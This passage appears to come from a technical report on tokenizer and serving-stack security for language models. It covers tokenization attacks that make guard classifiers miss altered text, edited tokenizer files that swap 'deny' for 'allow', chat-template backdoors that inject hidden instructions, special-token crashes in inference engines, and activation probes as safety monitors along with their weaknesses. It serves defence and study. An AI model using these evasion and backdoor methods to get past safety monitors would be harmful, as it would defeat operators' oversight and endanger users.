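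The Hacker News (2025) reported that an attack called TokenBreak made classifiers with byte-pair or WordPiece tokenizers miss altered text that the target still understood, while classifiers with Unigram tokenizers resisted it. HiddenLayer, the security company that developed the attack, recommends models with Unigram tokenizers.

It is reasonable to prefer a Unigram classifier when two classifiers are otherwise equal, since it resists a known attack. But this gives no general guarantee, because a Unigram classifier is still a trained model, and resistance to one way of altering text is little evidence of resistance to others. The tokenizer also comes with the model family, so when comparing families it is hard to separate the tokenizer's effect from the effects of model size and training data.

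Most current models use byte-pair encoding, so a Unigram guard will often split text differently from the main model and fail the strong version of the fifth guarantee. Developers who want identical tokens have to give the guard the main model's tokenizer, whatever its algorithm. One way is to build the guard by further training a model from the same family.

### How much an unusual split matters

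A difference in tokens would matter less if models ignored how text was split. Zheng and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models largely understand noncanonical tokenizations. To investigate why, they tested the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Both could repeat an unusually split word more than 90 percent of the time. But when they had to choose between a misspelled word and a correctly spelled one with an unusual split, they found the misspelling only 48 and 56 percent of the time, about chance.

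Both the base model and the tuned model recognize the word but seem to treat the unusual split as a spelling mistake. The base model then imitates these apparent mistakes, while the tuned model answers normally. The chat template was essential for the normal answers. When the experimenters fine-tuned a small Llama model without one, the share of common English words in its output fell from 78.6 to 7.0 percent.

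Most of this evidence is in English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three instruction-tuned models in 27 languages. The table shows how much of its normal score each model lost, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
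| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama lost only 12.3 percent with random splits in the English tests by Zheng and colleagues, although Ghosh and Jyothi used different benchmarks. Longer input does not explain the losses. When Ghosh and Jyothi kept only splits within 5 percent of the canonical length on one benchmark, most of the gap remained.

It is hard to predict from these results how well a guard would perform. A guard typically gives a one-word verdict, much like a multiple-choice answer. Zheng and colleagues found multiple-choice answers more fragile than free-form ones, perhaps because the model can build on its own normally tokenized text in a longer reply. Ghosh and Jyothi found free-form answers more fragile, so a developer would have to test the guard itself.

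Research has also linked noncanonical tokenizations to weaker safety behaviour.

### What a text-only interface guarantees

Because a tokenizer always splits the same text in the same way, a caller who can send only text cannot choose the split. In the toy system, sending abc always gives the single token 6, never the pair 5, 3 or the pair 1, 7. The caller can still change the tokens by changing the text, but then the filter receives the changed text too.

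Guards are easier to test when a service accepts only text, because the operator has to consider just one way the guard's tokenizer splits each text and one way the main model's does. A service that accepts token IDs loses this advantage.

The guarantee limits what callers can do, but the server may still produce unusual splits. *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) explains that appending text can change the tokens near the join. If the toy server has already encoded ab as 5 and then receives c, encoding c separately produces the sequence 5, 3, while encoding abc together produces 6.

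Servers have good reason to reuse old tokens. In the coding-agent traffic that *TokTier* (2026) measured, the median call added about 1,400 characters to a context of 86,000 to 123,000 tokens. But if a server encodes the new text alone, the model will sometimes receive a different split from the one a filter gets by tokenizing the complete text, even with the same tokenizer. TokTier, a tokenizing system, avoids this mismatch by encoding the new text together with a short stretch of the old.

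### Re-encoding a model's own output

A model can also write noncanonical tokens, because it generates one token at a time and isn't restricted to the tokens that the merge rules would produce. Suppose the toy model writes ab and then c, which is 5, 3. The server decodes this to abc, but if it later encodes abc, it gets 6. *T1* (2026), which describes training an agent for command-line tasks, defines token drift as a failure to recover the original tokens when decoded text is encoded again. In the notation for canonical lists, this means E(D(x)) ≠ x.

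Agent Lightning, a Microsoft Research project for training agents, named the effect "retokenization drift" in the post on vLLM's blog. In its example, a model writes "HAVING" as H and AVING, but the tokenizer splits the same word into HAV and ING. The post also lists tool-call rewriting and template differences as causes of drift, though both usually change the text as well.

Drift with unchanged text seems to be rare. Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded 2,048 outputs from each of four models in each of three settings. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, had the highest rate, with changes in 5.2 percent of its outputs in one setting. Only one of Qwen3-8B's 6,144 outputs changed. At most 0.08 percent of tokens changed in any setting. Most changes merged pieces that the model had written separately, as in the toy example. The outputs were solutions to arithmetic and school mathematics problems,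 so the rates could differ for code or other languages.

Even rare changes matter for logs. A text-only log doesn't record whether the model wrote token 5 followed by token 3, or the single token 6. Rerunning the model on the logged text gives it token 6, which may change its internal activity and its next words. The text is enough for reading the conversation, but an investigator trying to reproduce a failure may be working with a different input.

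In multi-turn agents, the model receives its own earlier output as input on every turn. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a server that rebuilds the whole prompt from structured messages each time. Ordinary text usually comes back as the same tokens, so the server can still reuse most of its earlier computation, but control tokens may change. In that study, some control tokens leaked into the text of the model's replies, and the server encoded them as ordinary tokens on the next turn. In the toy system, the model writes 8, the server decodes it to @@, and a safe encoder returns 4, 4. A shared encoder can cause the opposite error. If the model quotes the marker as 4, 4, the encoder turns it into 8 on the next turn, which creates a false boundary in the conversation without any attacker.

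### What drift does to training

Reinforcement learning makes the tokens that led to a good result more likely. If the trainer receives only text, it may raise the probability of token 6 when the model wrote tokens 5 and 3. Dong and Qin measured how much such a change affects one training update. They computed one update from a batch of outputs and another from the same outputs with some tokens split in two. They compared the distance between these updates with the distance between updates from two different batches. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as replacing the whole batch.

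They also give a mathematical argument for why changing the size of the update cannot remove the difference. Take a simple model of the four strings aa, ab, ba and bb, and suppose training rewards ab. If each string is one token, a step of size λ lowers the score of every other string in proportion to its probability π. The ratio between ba and bb then changes according to

Δ log(π(ba) / π(bb)) = λ(π(bb) − π(ba)).

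With λ = 1, π(ba) = 0.1 and π(bb) = 0.3, the ratio of π(ba) to π(bb) rises from 0.33 to 0.41. If each letter is a token instead, rewarding ab changes only the choice of first letter and the choice after a. The ratio depends only on the choice after b, so it stays the same. Unless ba and bb are equally likely, the two versions agree only if neither changes. The proof covers tables of probabilities, not neural networks, whose parameters affect many predictions at once.

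It is less certain whether this makes trained models worse. Dong and Qin trained 18 pairs of models on the same mathematics outputs, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model trained on the original tokens did better in 14 pairs. Its average advantage across all 18 was 1.6 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval ran from −1.2 to 3.8. Even the lowest rate of splitting in their update experiments, 3 percent of tokens, was nearly 40 times the highest rate of drift they found. The Agent Lightning team reports that drift makes training unstable, but its account includes causes of drift that change the text, and these may contribute more to the instability.

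### Keeping the original tokens

Software can avoid drift by storing token IDs. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the IDs of the prompt and the reply together with the text. Hugging Face recommends never re-encoding decoded tokens. The server adds the model's tokens to a running list, uses the decoded text only to find tool calls, and encodes only the new tool results. This works if adding a tool result doesn't change any of the template's earlier output. Of 19 model families that Hugging Face tested, only Qwen3 failed to meet this condition, and a one-line change to its template fixed it.

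Callers can choose how the server splits a text if it accepts token IDs from them, but not if it only returns IDs. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training software that handles this well. The agent exchanges ordinary messages with the server, which stores the IDs itself and overrides any token fields the agent supplies.

Miles also checks its stored list against a newly rendered prompt. According to LMSYS, it first compares the sequence of control tokens that mark message boundaries, then the text between them. It tolerates different splits of the same text but treats any difference in those control tokens as a bug. An operator could adapt this check to look for forged boundaries in a deployed system, provided a safe encoder produced the newly rendered prompt. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) treats a rising share of mismatches as a warning sign in a production coding agent, because it suggests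 that a change in the agent's software has altered what the model receives.

Stored tokens can also create a mismatch. If an agent sends its history back as text, the model answers a re-encoded prompt. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) points out that replacing that prompt with the stored tokens during training gives the model a different input from the one it answered. The training software and the deployed server therefore need to follow the same rule about whether to reuse stored tokens or re-encode the text.

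### The same tokens, a different reading

A guard and a model that receive identical tokens can still interpret them differently, because each learned their meanings separately. The guard must also identify which part of its input to judge, because its prompt contains a policy and the untrusted text in one list of tokens, just as the main model's prompt mixes instructions with data.

Reserved tokens can be put around the untrusted text, but training seems to matter more. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) found that unforgeable boundary tokens changed its main results by under one percentage point. In StruQ's earlier tests on its main models, delimiters in ordinary text worked about as well as reserved tokens after the same training.

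### Comparing the defences

Three defences deal with different parts of the problem.

| Defence | Different text | Different tokens | Different reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared, normalized text | prevents it | no effect | no effect |
| Guard trained on varied splits | no effect | may reduce the harm | no effect |
| Classifier on the main model's activations | prevents it | prevents it | can still occur |

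Giving the filter and the model the same text takes the least work, since the server only has to run the filter after its last change to the text. The server should also give the filter the same context as the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). An older system had one classifier for prompts and another that judged replies on their own. They replaced both with a single "exchange classifier" that judged each reply together with its prompt. In tests where people tried to defeat the safeguards, serious failures fell from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000, while the filter used 50 percent more compute. The old rate would give about 4 failures in 226,000 attempts, so the improvement could partly be chance.

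Training on varied splits adds no computation when the guard runs, but the results so far are modest. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 30 copies each of 1,116 English science questions and tested it in many languages.

| Training | Accuracy, canonical | Accuracy, random splits | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 71.8 | 8.5% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2 | 73.7 | 9.4% |
| 30 copies with varied splits | 81.8 | 74.8 | 8.6% |

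Ghosh and Jyothi call the method effective. It raised accuracy on both canonical and randomly split inputs, but the relative loss from random splits stayed almost the same as before training. Training on canonical copies alone increased that loss, and the varied copies mainly avoided this increase. The method was also tested on science questions, which are a poor substitute for a guard's verdicts, so it remains unproven for guards.

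### Classifiers that use the model's activations

An activation is one of the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes a token. A classifier that takes activations as input needs no tokenizer of its own, so it cannot be given different text or tokens than the model was. The role probes described earlier work this way. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have developed similar probes to detect harmful requests.

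Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe, which scores each token for harm by multiplying the model's activations by learned weights and adding the results. During training, they average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token does not trigger an alarm. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. For one open model, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate model needs about 8 billion.

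In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 percent of the total, to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65. The table compares this system with earlier versions and sets the oldest version's compute use at 100.

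| System | Computing cost | Serious failures per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The large saving is much better established than the gain in security. The last system had one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, which is too few failures to distinguish its failure rate from those of the two systems before it. Anthropic measured the last system's refusal rate in December 2025 by running it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything.

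*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports similar savings in detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Flash only when the probe was uncertain, about 8 percent of the time, gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. With a different setting, the combination still did better than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. The work informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini.

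The Google study also shows that a probe can misclassify a prompt even when it has exactly the right input. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Suppose 10 tokens in a prompt of 1,000 each score 5 for harm and the others score −1. The average is −0.94, so a probe that averages its scores classifies the prompt as harmless. Kramár and colleagues improved detection on long prompts by using the highest scores instead. Their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the probes.

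Perfect agreement between filter and model is also not always desirable, since a filter that makes the same mistakes as the model cannot catch them. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and the separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone. A guard with its own tokenizer can therefore be a useful second check, even though it fails the strong version of the fifth guarantee.

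Activation classifiers are less convenient than text filters in other ways. They can judge a text only after the main model has processed it, so they can stop a reply or a tool call but cannot keep hostile text away from the model. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) notes that scoring takes little extra computation only if the text has already passed through the monitored model and the server has kept the activations. Checking old logs requires running the model again, and the result may differ if the log contains text but no token IDs. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that an activation classifier is also tied to one version of a model, whereas a text filter is easier to reuse. A provider that changes the model's weights must therefore retest the classifier, even if the tokenizer and the filter's text stay the same.

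## Tokenizer files and the software that serves the model

A test of a tokenizer, guard or classifier applies only to the files and program used in the test. The sixth guarantee requires the deployed server to use the same files and interpret them the same way. The server's software must also handle every token ID safely, because some IDs make it do more than look up a vector.

### Changing what a word maps to

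A tokenizer file is plain text that anyone with write access can edit, whereas a model's weights are not human-readable. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*, a post by the company's AI security testers, explains why this makes the file a convenient target. Developers may reuse one tokenizer for hundreds of derived models and usually don't change it when they retrain a model, so few people have a reason to open the file again.

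In the post's example, an intruder replaces the ID for the word "deny" with the ID for "allow". When a user then writes an instruction to deny access, the model receives an instruction to allow it. The intruder needs write access either to the online repository or to the folder where Hugging Face's library keeps its local copy. The library loads the edited file because it does not check that each vocabulary entry has a unique ID. A similar edit can corrupt the model's replies. The model correctly chooses the token for "deny", but the decoder outputs "allow" to whatever program acts on the reply.

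In the toy tokenizer, abc has ID 6 and bc has ID 7. The table shows what happens if somebody gives both entries ID 7 or swaps their IDs.

| File | ID for abc | What that ID means to the model | Text after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | abc | abc |
| Both entries have ID 7 | 7 | bc | abc or bc |
| The two IDs swapped | 7 | bc | abc |

With either edit, a log of the user's text contains abc although the model received the token for bc. An investigator with only that log would see a normal request followed by a reply they couldn't explain, which is why NVIDIA warns against logging only strings. After a swap, decoding a log of token IDs with the edited file also gives abc, so the investigator has to decode it with a known good copy of the tokenizer.

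NVIDIA expects intruders to combine this technique with another attack that gives them the necessary access. Someone who already has that access can often do worse things to a server, but an edited tokenizer is small, lasting and easy to overlook. But the edit affects every use of the word in every prompt and reply, so changing a common word should soon produce answers that people notice.

### What each check can detect

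Because Hugging Face's library follows a repository's main branch by default, a server that downloads its files again may get a different tokenizer. Pinning the download to an exact revision prevents this, but it does not protect the local copy afterward. To protect that copy, the operator needs a checksum, a short value computed from a file's contents that changes if any byte of the file does. The server computes the checksum before starting and does not start if it differs from the approved value.

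An intruder may alter the tokenizer file, or point the program to another copy, after the original has passed a check, so NVIDIA recommends verifying the tokenizer at run time as well as in storage. Access control limits who could make such a change. The account that runs the server needs permission to read the tokenizer but not to write to it, and the approved checksums belong somewhere that an intruder with access to the tokenizer cannot reach.

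Operators can also run a round-trip test, which encodes sample text, decodes the result and checks that the same text comes back (D(E(s)) = s). If abc and bc share an ID, the decoder can return only one of them, so the test fails for the other. But the test passes after a swap, because the encoder and the decoder both use the edited file. A stronger test compares the token IDs with a list recorded from the approved tokenizer. Comparing the whole vocabulary table is better still, since sample text may not contain the altered word.

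Neither of these tests fully replaces the checksum. Zhan and colleagues showed that the protection provided by Hugging Face's split_special_tokens option depends on a label in the tokenizer's file. A wrong label does not change any vocabulary entry.

A checksum proves only that a file has not changed since somebody approved it. It helps little when a developer deliberately replaces a model's tokenizer, because the new files are supposed to differ. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) studies such transplants, in which a model receives vocabulary entries from another model, together with reconstructed vectors. It warns that one of the unused reserved entries found in many tokenizers could acquire a new function without changing the size of the vocabulary, so inspecting the files alone would not reveal the change. It recommends comparing the model's behaviour before and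 after the transplant, with tests aimed at the tokens the model produces.

### Chat templates as programs

The chat template usually comes with the tokenizer, and the server trusts it just as much. Most templates are programs in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, and the server runs them on every request. In GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses, the template sits in the same file as the weights. Model makers typically publish full-precision weights, and volunteers convert these into the smaller GGUF files that many people download. Any of those volunteers could change the template without changing the weights.

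In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered templates to add hidden instructions to the prompt when conditions chosen by the attacker were met. They tested the attack across 18 models from seven families and four serving engines. When the conditions were met, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 percent, but otherwise it did not measurably change. On AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in 69 percent of cases with GPT-OSS-20B, 61 percent with Mistral-8B and 19 percent with Qwen3-8B, compared with at most 0.8 percent when the conditions were not met. Trying out a downloaded model on ordinary questions would therefore not reveal the attack.

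A safe encoder does not help against this attack. Even nameless tokenization treats the template's own output as trusted, so the hidden instruction reaches the model as part of a genuine system message.

Fogel and colleagues describe the added text as unreachable by defences that work on the input, which is true of a filter that checks only the user's message. A filter that checks the full prompt after the server applies the template does receive the added text, but may have trouble distinguishing it from the operator's own instructions.

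The team also uploaded altered files to Hugging Face, and the platform's security scan of one of them raised no warning. The scanners look for malware and unsafe data formats, and a template is ordinary text. The researchers had informed both Hugging Face and LM Studio, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

A template is much easier to inspect than a set of weights. An operator can extract it from the file and compare it line by line with the one the model's maker published. Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical at scale, because many organizations customize their templates for good reasons and the comparison would flag every customized template. This is a bigger problem for a platform than for a single operator, who can review a template once and then compare each new file with the approved copy.

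Even a platform may have far fewer templates to review than files. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates, so one review would cover about 575 files on average. The review has to cover every template in a file, not only the main one. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* surveyed all metadata fields whose names begin with the standard template name.

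Some templates can attack the server as well as the model. Engines normally run templates in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do. CERT/CC's *SGLang's reranking endpoint (/v1/rerank) achieves Remote Code Execution (RCE)* (2026) reports that one function of SGLang, another serving engine, ran templates without a sandbox, so a template in a malicious model file could run its own code on the server. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected and the severity as 9.8 out of 10. The Python package for llama.cpp had a similar flaw in 2024. A sandbox prevents this kind of attack but doesn't stop a template from adding hidden instructions, because templates normally add text to the prompt.

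### A placeholder without an image

Control tokens can also affect a server directly. At the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025, Ding, Xu and colleagues showed that reserved tokens in ordinary text requests could crash serving engines (*Token Injection Crashing LLM Inference With Special Tokens*). Their abstract lists six affected engines, including vLLM, SGLang and Ollama, as well as hosted platforms from companies such as Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. It also mentions interrupted chats and contaminated context.

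The main examples involve models that accept images. Such a model's prompt contains placeholder tokens that mark where the image belongs, and the engine uses them to match the prompt with the image data. Suppose the toy tokenizer reserves ID 10 as the placeholder. The engine counts how often ID 10 occurs and reads that many entries from a table of image sizes. If a user sends no image but types the placeholder's text, and a shared encoder converts it to ID 10, the engine counts one image and tries to read its size from an empty table.

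What happens next depends on the programming language. Python raises an error when a program reads past the end of a list. vLLM had no code to handle this error, so the part of the engine that runs the model could stop. A program in C or C++ may instead read whatever is in memory beyond the table. Ding and colleagues traced Ollama's crash to such an out-of-bounds access. In NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, they found that one request could corrupt the engine's state and a later one could crash it.

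The forged placeholder is therefore both a prompt problem and a memory-safety problem. The encoder lets text produce a control token, and the engine assumes that image data exists for that token. Fixing the encoder blocks the attack through text, but a caller who can submit token IDs could still send ID 10, so the engine also needs to check that the number of placeholders matches the number of images before it reads the table.

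Ding and colleagues used an automated testing tool to look for ways to read or alter other users' conversations and found none. They had no access to the services' internals, and they call for more research. So far, the evidence shows a threat to availability, and its seriousness depends on how many users share an engine. Meta classified the problem as one in which users harm only themselves, but on other engines one request brought down the whole server.

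According to the researchers, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft have fixed their services. The developers of SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Ollama and Hugging Face's engine had not responded by the time of the talk, and those of MLX did not consider the problem a vulnerability. According to one slide, almost no open model has Hugging Face's protection against such tokens turned on, and serving engines fail to start when it is on. An operator whose engine fails to start this way could encode messages outside the engine and pass it token IDs, as Yang and colleagues did in their experiments.

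### What the advisories record

The slides listed vLLM as fixed in 2025, but the official records from May 2026 list every version from 0.6.1 up to, but not including, 0.20.0 as affected. An operator who relied on the slides might have kept running a vulnerable version. GCVE's *GHSA-HPV8-X276-M59F* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory, credits Ding and Xu and states that a crashed worker may stay down until someone restarts it.

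The records also differ on severity. The flaw is rated high in the advisory's text but medium, with a score of 6.5, in MITRE's *vLLM* (2026), the entry in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws. That score is based on the attacker having a basic account on the system, although according to the description in the same entry, none is necessary. A later vLLM flaw has identical ratings except that no account is required, and its score is 7.5. The higher figure seems more appropriate for a service open to the public.

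In that later flaw, the invalid token came from the engine. NVD's *CVE-2026-54234 Detail* describes an error in speculative decoding, in which a fast draft model proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. Engines number tokens from zero, so a vocabulary of 100 entries has IDs 0 to 99. Under certain workloads, vLLM could produce an ID one past the end of the vocabulary (100 in this example), convert it to −1 and feed it back into the draft model, which crashed the engine. The requests were valid and needed no forged marker, so no encoder or text filter could have prevented the crash. OSV's *CVE-2026-54234* (2026) dates the record to July.

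The table adds three other flaws in the same area. Each score is out of 10.

| Software | Cause | Affected versions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | vocabulary in a malicious model file | before b5662 | 8.8 |
| llama.cpp | input text during tokenization | before b5721 | 8.6 |
| vLLM | image or video placeholder without data | 0.6.1 to before 0.20.0 | 6.5 |
| vLLM | invalid token ID from the engine itself | before 0.24.0 | 7.5 |
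| vLLM | request that contains only vectors | 0.12.0 to before 0.24.0 | 6.5 |
| SGLang | chat template in a malicious model file | before 0.5.11 | 9.8 |

The two llama.cpp flaws corrupt memory, which can be more serious than a crash. In OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025), a vocabulary entry from a model file overflows the memory allocated for it. In OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025), the tokenizer compares sizes incorrectly and can write past the end of its output. In both cases the tokenizer itself is vulnerable, so a check after tokenization would come too late.

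INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) describes a flaw that bypasses the tokenizer. Some vLLM servers accept vectors in place of text, and with certain models a request containing only vectors shut down the whole server. NVD's *CVE-2025-15514 Detail* reports that Ollama up to version 0.13.5 could also crash because it did not verify that the data it received was a valid image.

### The same files in different engines

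Two engines can turn the same text into different IDs even with unaltered files and no security flaws. One reason is that their libraries have different defaults for marker text, so one engine may turn the toy message ab@@c into 5, 8, 3 and another into 5, 4, 4, 3.

Startup options can have the same effect within a single engine. The documentation for vLLM's chat code describes a placeholder for vectors that the server registers as an additional special token only when the operator enables that feature. Two servers with the same version of vLLM and the same model files can therefore treat the same string differently, one as a special token and the other as ordinary text, and comparing checksums of the files would not reveal the difference.

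Normalization is another possible source of differences. An engine with its own tokenizer code has to reproduce every step the original file specifies, including the normalizer. If it skips the normalizer, it could damage accented letters, as Zhan and colleagues' shortcut did, and still pass any test that uses only English.

An operator therefore has to test the sixth guarantee by sending sample text through the running server, with its actual startup options, and comparing the resulting token IDs with the approved list. vLLM has an option to return these IDs, which makes the comparison straightforward. The samples should include marker strings, accented letters, unusual spaces and invisible characters, because engines are most likely to differ on these. The operator has to repeat the test after every update, including the security updates in the table above.

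### More tokens for the same text

All of these checks can pass even if the model has changed how it uses the tokenizer. *FragToken* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) considers a company that hires a contractor to adapt a model, and a contractor who secretly trains it to write its answers in shorter tokens. The contractor does not touch the tokenizer, so its checksum stays the same. The weights change, but the company expects that from the work it ordered.

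In the toy system, such a model might write abc as 1, 2, 3 instead of 6. The decoded text is the same, but the model runs three times, once for each token. The study measures this by re-encoding each reply and dividing its original token count by the number of tokens in the canonical tokenization, |x| / |E(D(x))|. This ratio is 3 for the toy reply and averaged 1.00 for unmodified models.

The table shows the average ratio over three benchmarks, the accuracy before and after the tampering, and the accuracy on one of those benchmarks, a set of school mathematics problems.

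| Model | Token ratio | Average accuracy | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.46 | 81.88 → 80.40 | 84.46 → 78.47 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.99 | 68.74 → 75.41 | 81.73 → 78.70 |
| Falcon3-7B | 2.09 | 83.55 → 82.10 | 88.70 → 83.93 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 2.23 | 82.28 → 81.62 | 79.91 → 74.68 |

Wang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minor, and the averages support this. However, every model lost 3 to 6 points in mathematics, so a company that tested its new model on mathematics problems might notice something wrong. Mathematics also had the fewest extra tokens, with ratios of 1.47 to 1.95.

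The length of the replies would not reveal the tampering. In a test with 50 requests, the altered model generated 2.56 times as many tokens as the original and took 2.44 times as long, but its visible replies were about 10 percent shorter, so a monitor that counts characters or words would record a slight drop. In the same study, five existing checks that look for strange prompts or repetitive replies flagged the altered model no more often than the original. None of them compares the number of tokens with the text.

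That comparison is easy for the operator. The server already has the token IDs, and re-encoding a reply takes far less computation than generating it. Since unmodified models rarely depart from the canonical tokenization, an alarm set at a ratio of 1.1 would leave a wide margin on both sides. Changing how the server samples tokens is a poor alternative. A strong repetition penalty lowered the ratio to 1.55 but also cut average accuracy to about 52 percent, and it harmed the original model almost as much.

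A provider can still inflate a bill in other ways when the ratio is near 1. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) studies dishonest providers who make the answers themselves longer, for example with a hidden instruction to add detail. The extra tokens can all be canonical, so an auditor has to compare the answers' length with that of answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the tokenizer is public, customers who receive only text can do part of the audit themselves by encoding each reply and comparing its token count with the number billed. However, any hidden reasoning that the provider charges for will also widen the difference.
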